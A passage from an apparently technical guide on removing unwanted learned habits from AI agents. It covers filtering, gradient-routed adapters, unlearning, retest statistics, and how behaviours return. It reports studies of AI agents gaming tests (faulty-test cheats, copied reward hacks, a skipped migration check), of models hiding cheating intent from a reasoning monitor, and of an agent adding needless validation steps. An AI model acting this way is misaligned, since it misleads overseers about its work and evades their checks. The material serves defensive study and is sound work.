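A defender can't claim that filtering guarantees slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful. Their objection is about proof of resistance, and they don't dispute that filtering can slow an attack.

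The defender can also argue that rescaling adds no facts. The one-number model learned in a single step because its input already contained the answer. A question about how to grow a virus doesn't contain the method, so an attacker still needs text that describes it. This argument is stronger for obscure facts than for skills a model could put together from ordinary knowledge.

To help settle the matter, the defender could try several learning rates, training algorithms and rescalings on both the filtered and the unfiltered model, then compare the fastest attack on each. The defender should score the attacks on facts left out of the retraining. The same precaution applies to unlearning. In one run with a small unlearned model, rescaling cut the time to relearn from 280 steps to 25, so a single relearning speed is a poor guide to the fastest possible attack.

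The risk also depends on who can change the weights. Anyone can rescale a model once its developer has published the weights, but only the supplier can change the model behind the shop's assistant. The main danger for that model is that ordinary retraining will restore a capability by accident, and the Wikipedia test in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works well against this.

### Habits that nobody named in advance

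All four methods require developers to name the unwanted subject before training and to find examples of it. They can do this for virology, which an online shop's assistant never needs. But nobody could have listed "skips the shop's migration check" when the model was first trained, because the check had not yet broken. A broader category such as "skips checks" would include a lot of legitimate engineering. Roland and colleagues distinguish their setting, where all the data is available from the start, from one where a model keeps learning as new data arrives.

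However, developers can apply the same idea when they retrain a model, by which time they know more about what can go wrong. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) add two adapters, which are small sets of new weights, to a model whose original weights stay frozen. While the model learns from rewards, a monitor flags attempts where it detects cheating. Flagged attempts change only the "forget" adapter, and the rest change both. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

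In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model solved number puzzles and returned each solution with a test of it. The monitor could detect only one trick, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model switched to another trick, which it used about 26% of the time. With the two adapters, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training but almost never after the researchers deleted the forget adapter. Its solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The second trick never became common, probably because the first already earned the reward.

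A 32-billion-parameter model trained in a similar way on records of coding agents didn't cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained on perfectly filtered records cheated on about 30% of them. The comparison used only one training run per method, and without that prompt most methods led to little cheating. Useful skills may also end up in the adapter that the developers delete, and that adapter may not capture kinds of cheating that weren't flagged.

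This suits the shop's shortcut of changing a test's expected result, because a monitor can look for altered tests. It wouldn't have caught the skipped migration check, because nobody knew until the twelfth week that skipping it was wrong. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) trains the model with a frozen adapter that already carries the unwanted trait, then removes the adapter before deployment. This method has the same limitation, because someone has to know the trait to build the adapter.

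### A separate adapter for each deployment

An adapter could instead hold everything that one deployment teaches the model, good and bad, without any labels. The most common kind, LoRA, adds a small correction to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$. With one adapter for each of the shop's three months, the weights would be

$$W = W_0 + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_3A_3$$

where each product $B_kA_k$ is what the model learned in month $k$. Deleting all three restores the original model exactly, so nothing from the deployment remains in its weights. Unlearning can't promise that.

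Agents can already learn this way. *CLaaS* (2026) trains an adapter on an agent's live work, *Macaron-V1* (2026) trains adapters for agents on a frozen model and selects among them in a separate step, and *LOCAL* (2026) does the training on a user's own computer. There is some evidence that removal works too. When Roland and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject on top of a filtered model, deleting an adapter removed its subject about as well as GRAM did, and the removal withstood the same short relearning test. But they removed labelled subjects straight after training, which is easier than removing a habit that an agent picked up over months of work.

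Deleting a single month is harder than deleting everything. If the supplier trains each adapter on top of the earlier ones, the later adapters depend on them. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains adapter layers one after another on successive slices of data, and removing one slice exactly requires switching off its layer and every later one. At the shop, the habit began in the first month, so the supplier would have to remove all three adapters.

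The supplier could train each month's adapter separately on the original model, but Roland and colleagues found that adding several LoRA adapters together generally made the model worse, including on the subjects the adapters were meant to teach. GRAM's modules combined without this loss, but developers have to build them in from the start of training.

Even if the second month's adapter were trained separately from the first month's, it would still learn to skip the check. The second month's sessions, which it would be trained on, came from an assistant that was already skipping the check because of the first month's mistake.

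Separate adapters therefore let the shop cleanly undo all of the deployment's retraining, but not remove a single habit. To keep the useful lessons, the supplier would still have to retrain without the sessions that skipped the check, though training new adapters takes less compute than retraining the whole model. The team would also have to remove the habit from the notes and skills, or next month's adapter would relearn it.

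*LiveLoRA* (2026) points out that when an adapter changes, a running agent's cache still holds results computed with the old one, and describes a way to update the adapter and the cache together. Without such a system, the team should close every open session when it removes an adapter and start new ones with an empty cache.

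## Testing the whole agent and keeping removed items out

Suppose the shop's team has deleted the note, repaired the skills, withdrawn `write_db` and had the supplier retrain the model without the sessions that skipped the migration check. Every store now passes its own inspection, but the assistant could still skip the check. A remaining note might say that deployments must finish within ten minutes, while the check takes fifteen and the deployment program still has an option to skip it. A reviewer would approve the note and the option separately, so the team would discover their combined effect only by watching the complete assistant deploy something.

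### Unlearned models inside an agent

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested what happens when an unlearned model becomes part of an agent. They used two 8-billion-parameter models that had learned 4,000 answers about 200 fictional authors, and tried to remove the 200 answers about ten of them. They compared gradient difference, NPO and KL minimisation. KL minimisation raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original ones. They then asked the models about the ten authors, running each model alone, with a memory store, with a search tool, and with both.

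The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100. Before unlearning, Qwen3-8B scored 43.6 on these questions. Afterwards it scored as follows:

| Unlearning method | Model alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 4.1 | 14.5 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 36.9 |
| NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 10.7 | 18.3 |

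Attaching the memory raised the score in five of six cases across both models, by 1 to 13 points. The two smallest rises could be due to chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers that unlearning had removed.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the memory, which held no record of the forgotten authors. Memories of other authors may have helped the model recall information that unlearning had suppressed but not removed. Or they may only have shown it how answers in this collection are usually phrased. If the correct answer is "The author was born in Taipei", the wrong answer "The author was born in Lisbon" shares five of its six words and scores 83.

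Attaching the same memory to a model that had never learned about these authors would help separate the two explanations. If that model's score rose as much, the memory would have restored nothing. The benchmark's design includes such a model, but the main results omit its scores.

With both memory and search, only one of the six cases scored higher than the model alone. The lower scores are weak evidence of forgetting, because search also halved the average score on questions the models should still have answered, from 34.9 to 17.3. With search attached, Qwen3-8B left 24% to 58% of questions blank.

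The results show that testing a model alone doesn't reliably show how the complete agent will perform. On Qwen3-8B, KL minimisation looked best in the first column and worst in the last. Searching can't explain that reversal, because the model used the search tool for only 0.5% of questions in that setting.

### A test of the complete agent

Lin and colleagues propose judging an agent by its worst setting, and requiring that it remain useful:

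$$\max_{c,\,\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\left[S(c,\alpha)\right] \le \epsilon_f \qquad\text{and}\qquad U_{\text{before}} - U_{\text{after}} \le \epsilon_r$$

Here $c$ is the setting, such as with or without memory, and $\alpha$ is the way of asking. $S$ measures how much of the removed material comes back, $U$ is performance on everything the agent should keep, and the team chooses the two limits $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_r$. By this standard, KL minimisation on Qwen3-8B scores 36.9 rather than 16.8. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so a team should rerun the worst setting before relying on its score.

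For the shop, a full test could go like this:

1. **Make a twin.** As in the paired test of a deleted memory, two copies of the assistant do the same staged work, but only one receives the developer's remark. Both start from the week-two checkpoint, and the team later applies its whole removal procedure to the copy that received the remark.
2. **Run both copies complete.** They have the same model version, tools, permissions and standing instructions as the live assistant.
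3. **Vary the request.** The team asks for a routine deployment, an urgent one, one where the check fails, and a deployment guide for a new colleague.
4. **Record actions.** The deployment program's log shows whether the check ran, even if the assistant never mentions skipping it, like the agent that silently followed a withdrawn preference.
5. **Let both copies learn again.** They do another month's worth of staged work, with their stores open for writing, and the team repeats the test.

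The last step matters because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a score taken right after a repair can't show whether the repair fixed the cause or only stopped the event. This procedure tests the team's removal method, but the live assistant has a longer history than either copy. The team should therefore also run the probes on a copy of the live assistant, before and after it resumes learning.

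The team has to decide how large a difference between the twins it could tolerate, then do enough runs to rule out a difference that large. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test rarely finds one even when it exists. If both twins skip the check in 5% of runs, it takes about 235 runs of each to show that the cleaned copy's rate is less than five percentage points higher. With that many runs, the cleaned copy has an 80% chance of passing, and a copy whose rate was really five points higher would have a 5% chance.

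### What 300 clean runs prove

The calculation is simpler if the team wants the bad behaviour never to occur. If the assistant skips the check with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no skips in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 1\%$ and 300 runs, this is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time. After a clean result, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For $n$ runs, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

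A limit of 1% may be far too high for a rare but serious harm. The shop makes about 1,000 deployments a year, so a 1% limit would allow ten skipped checks a year. If one in ten skipped checks led to damaged customer orders, the team could expect about one accident a year. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

As with the confirmation rule, staging the dangerous situation makes each run more informative. Suppose only one real deployment in 50 has both a failing check and a deadline, the assistant has no reason to skip the check otherwise, and every test run includes both. A 1% limit on skipped checks in the test then corresponds to 0.02% of ordinary deployments, or about one skipped check in five years, if the team has staged the right situation.

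The runs also have to be independent. If the team repeats 30 scenarios ten times each, and the assistant always handles a given scenario the same way, the team has only 30 independent results and the limit is almost 10%. Results from before the assistant resumed learning don't count towards the later test either, because its stores have changed.

If testing can't rule out a harm, the team needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the assistant's behaviour. Here the team could set the deployment program to run only if the migration check has passed.

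### What the removal may break

A removal can also damage things the team wanted to keep. *Harness Continual Learning* (Kang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, memories, tools, skills and selection rules around the model. The paper uses the term "harness-level forgetting" for cases where an edit to the harness makes the agent fail at something it used to do reliably, even though the model hasn't changed. For example, a memory edit can change what the agent retrieves for an old question, and a revised skill can change how it uses a tool.

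Their remedy is to retest old successes before adopting any edit. The system keeps a set of earlier cases that the agent can't see while working or proposing edits. It then counts the losses:

$$D = \sum_{a} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the old harness solves } a \text{ and the new one fails}\right]$$

It adopts an edit only if performance on the current task improves, the new harness is valid, and $D$ is within a fixed budget. The experiments tested four budgets on a sequence of four reasoning tasks, with 80 earlier cases for each previous task. Forgetting here is the average drop from a task's best score to its final score.

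| Permitted losses per edit | Average forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39% | 61.25% |
| 1 | 1.22% | 63.46% |
| 3 | 2.00% | 62.04% |
| No limit | 3.45% | 60.13% |

Even a budget of zero allowed some forgetting, because the retained cases are only a sample of what the agent can do. On household tasks, forgetting was 10.94% with no limit and 2.64% with a budget of zero. On the same four reasoning tasks with a newer model, forgetting stayed below half a percent either way. The version with no limit was also more accurate there, so a stricter budget doesn't always make a better agent.

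These edits were meant to improve the agent, but the same gate would also work for removals. The shop would require the unwanted behaviour to become less frequent, then rerun tasks the assistant had previously done correctly, including cases where it rightly stopped and asked for approval. It should give those safety cases their own budget, because with a single budget, losing an approval step would count the same as losing the format of a sales report.

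The shop would also need more than one run per case. If the assistant succeeds at each of 80 old cases 95% of the time, a harmless edit has less than a 2% chance of passing all 80 in one round, so a budget of zero failures would reject almost every edit.

Storing smaller items reduces this kind of damage. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes A-MEM, a memory system that reads, writes and forgets one fact at a time. This avoids the loss of neighbouring facts that can occur in a system that overwrites whole paragraphs.

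An agent can lose old abilities as it adapts to new tasks, even if no one removes them. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this "capability erosion". In the paper's memory experiment, average accuracy on old mathematics problems fell from 83.9% to 81.6% after the agent updated its memory for new ones. When the system protected memories that had proved reliable, accuracy was 83.3%.

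In another experiment, an agent that rewrote its workflow for difficult customer service tasks ended up scoring 41.8% on simple ones, compared with 52.8% for an agent whose rewrites had to preserve the original goals and constraints. Both scores were taken after adaptation, so they don't measure how much either agent had lost. The difference, 35 tasks against 27 out of 68, could be chance. If it isn't, a plausible explanation is that the first agent kept adding validation steps that helped on hard tasks, until they began to reject valid actions on easy ones.

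Erosion complicates the shop's test because an assistant that has become worse at deploying may skip fewer checks only because it completes fewer deployments. Comparing it with the twin helps, since the twin does the same work and should lose about as much ability.

Protection against erosion can also make removal harder. Yu and colleagues choose each update by minimising

$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\Omega$$

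where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on new tasks, $\Omega$ measures how far the update departs from what worked before, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. In the memory version, an entry becomes harder to delete each time the agent's own checks support it. The shop's faulty note seemed to work at every deployment for weeks, so it would have earned this protection. A team that uses such a system needs a way to override it.

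### How removed items come back

Even after a complete removal, the agent may invent the old behaviour again if the task still rewards it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments that show how easily this can happen. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions were not to write code specially for the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

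Most experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. In one, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a sentence saying that work passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Among 68 agents working in teams without that sentence, four cheated. Neither group had an earlier cheat to copy. At the shop, if every deployment that finishes counts as a success and the migration check is the slowest step, even an assistant with empty stores has a reason to skip the check.

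A removed item can also come back through material that survives. An item derived from it may still contain the old instruction, and old deployment logs may contain enough evidence for the agent to work it out again. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes TrackRL, a system that relies on regeneration. TrackRL writes skills from failed attempts, so if the model loses an ability after the matching skill has been retired, new failures can lead the system to write that skill again. This is useful when the agent needs the skill, but the same process could restore an unsafe shortcut.

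The problem also came up in an online discussion of GRAM, Roland and colleagues' method for training a model with removable modules. Someone asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and rederive any missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, and that the same question applies to filtering training data. A model without virology knowledge would have to read millions of tokens on the subject to acquire it, which takes computing power. If the developer runs the model itself, it can also monitor what the model reads and intervene before the model produces dangerous instructions.

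This answer is convincing for a large body of specialist knowledge but much weaker for a habit like skipping a check, which an agent can work out again from one failed deployment and a list of the program's options. Neither would look suspicious to a monitor.

Finally, an agent can pick up an item from other agents. In Vaid's team experiments, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code. Among agents who saw a cheat labelled as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model in the study and in two open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In 72 of 84 cases, agents also copied a cheat that the record presented as their own earlier work.

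Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. The record included code that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could pass. Vaid leaves open whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. The low rate among agents that saw only honest work suggests that deletion would help, at least for agents that had not yet read the cheat.

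Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. Of these agents, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent had started with an empty record, a gap that could be chance. Ending the session may therefore remove much of the influence, provided that the notes don't carry it.

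In networks of 256 agents, each seeing the code of six neighbours, a single planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for the others. The spread depended heavily on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

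Cleaning one assistant is therefore not enough if the shop has another that also deploys software. The second assistant's scripts and logs may show the skip option next to the word "successful", and the first will read them the next time it looks for an example.

### Exclusion lists, archives, rewards and retests

TrackRL keeps a permanent list of skills it has removed as harmful. It rejects any proposed skill whose text has a similarity of 0.90 or more to one on the list, so a reworded copy that scores 0.85 gets through. For example, if the list contains "Skip the migration check when deploying", advice to deploy in "fast mode" might be accepted. The list could also block a good skill. "Never skip the migration check when deploying" adds only one word to the harmful version, so it might be rejected.

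TrackRL counts a skill as harmful only if even an optimistic estimate of its effect on task success is below zero, so a shortcut that improves results would never reach the list. The experiments switched off all forms of removal together, so they don't show how much the list itself contributes.

*SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps retired skills in an archive called a graveyard, which prevents the system from adding a new skill with the same name as a retired one. On spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 56.5% with the graveyard and 50.4% without it, so even this simple block seems useful. But it would not stop a copy with identical text and a new name, and the graveyard held at most 50 skills in these experiments.

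An archive of removed skills is more useful for investigating problems than for keeping those skills from returning. Investigators can compare a suspicious new skill with an old one, or restore a skill they removed by mistake. As with the archive of deleted notes, the agent should not have access to it, because Vaid's results suggest that some agents would copy a bad example even if it were labelled as rejected.

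The shop could avoid relying on wording by testing what a new skill does. The team would run each deployment skill the assistant proposes on a copy of the systems, with a harmful database change, and reject the skill if the check doesn't run. This takes more work than comparing text, but it would catch reworded and renamed copies if the test triggers the behaviour.

Changing the reward addresses the cause of the behaviour. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The shop could count a deployment as successful only if the migration check ran, and make the check faster. The effect can vary between models. When the record included a statement that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna.

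The team also has to be careful about what it penalises. Vaid cites an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised models when a monitor found cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but hid their intent. A reward based on the deployment program's log is harder to satisfy with a misleading explanation.

Warnings can slow the spread of cheating between agents, especially if they arrive early. After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled records, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 with one warning and to 2 with two warnings.

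Scheduled retests can detect an item that has returned by any of these routes, but they can't prevent its return. If the assistant again skips the check almost every time, two or three runs will reveal it, but if it does so in only 1% of deployments, the team again needs about 300 runs.

| Defence | The task still rewards the item | Surviving items regenerate it | Other agents pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
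| Exclusion list based on similarity | Blocks close copies, but the agent can keep producing new wordings | Blocks close copies that the agent saves as skills | Doesn't affect what the agent reads in a shared record |
| Archive that blocks old names | Blocks only a skill with the same name | Blocks only a skill with the same name | Doesn't affect what the agent reads in a shared record |
| Changing the reward | Removes the incentive | Gives the agent less reason to use the item | Reduces copying, by an amount that varies between models |
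| Scheduled retests | Detect the behaviour after it returns | Detect the behaviour after it returns | Detect the behaviour after it returns |

With a weekly retest, the shop could make up to 20 deployments before it noticed the habit was back. It should therefore also retest after events likely to restore the habit, such as the monthly retraining, a change of model, or a new connection to another assistant's records.
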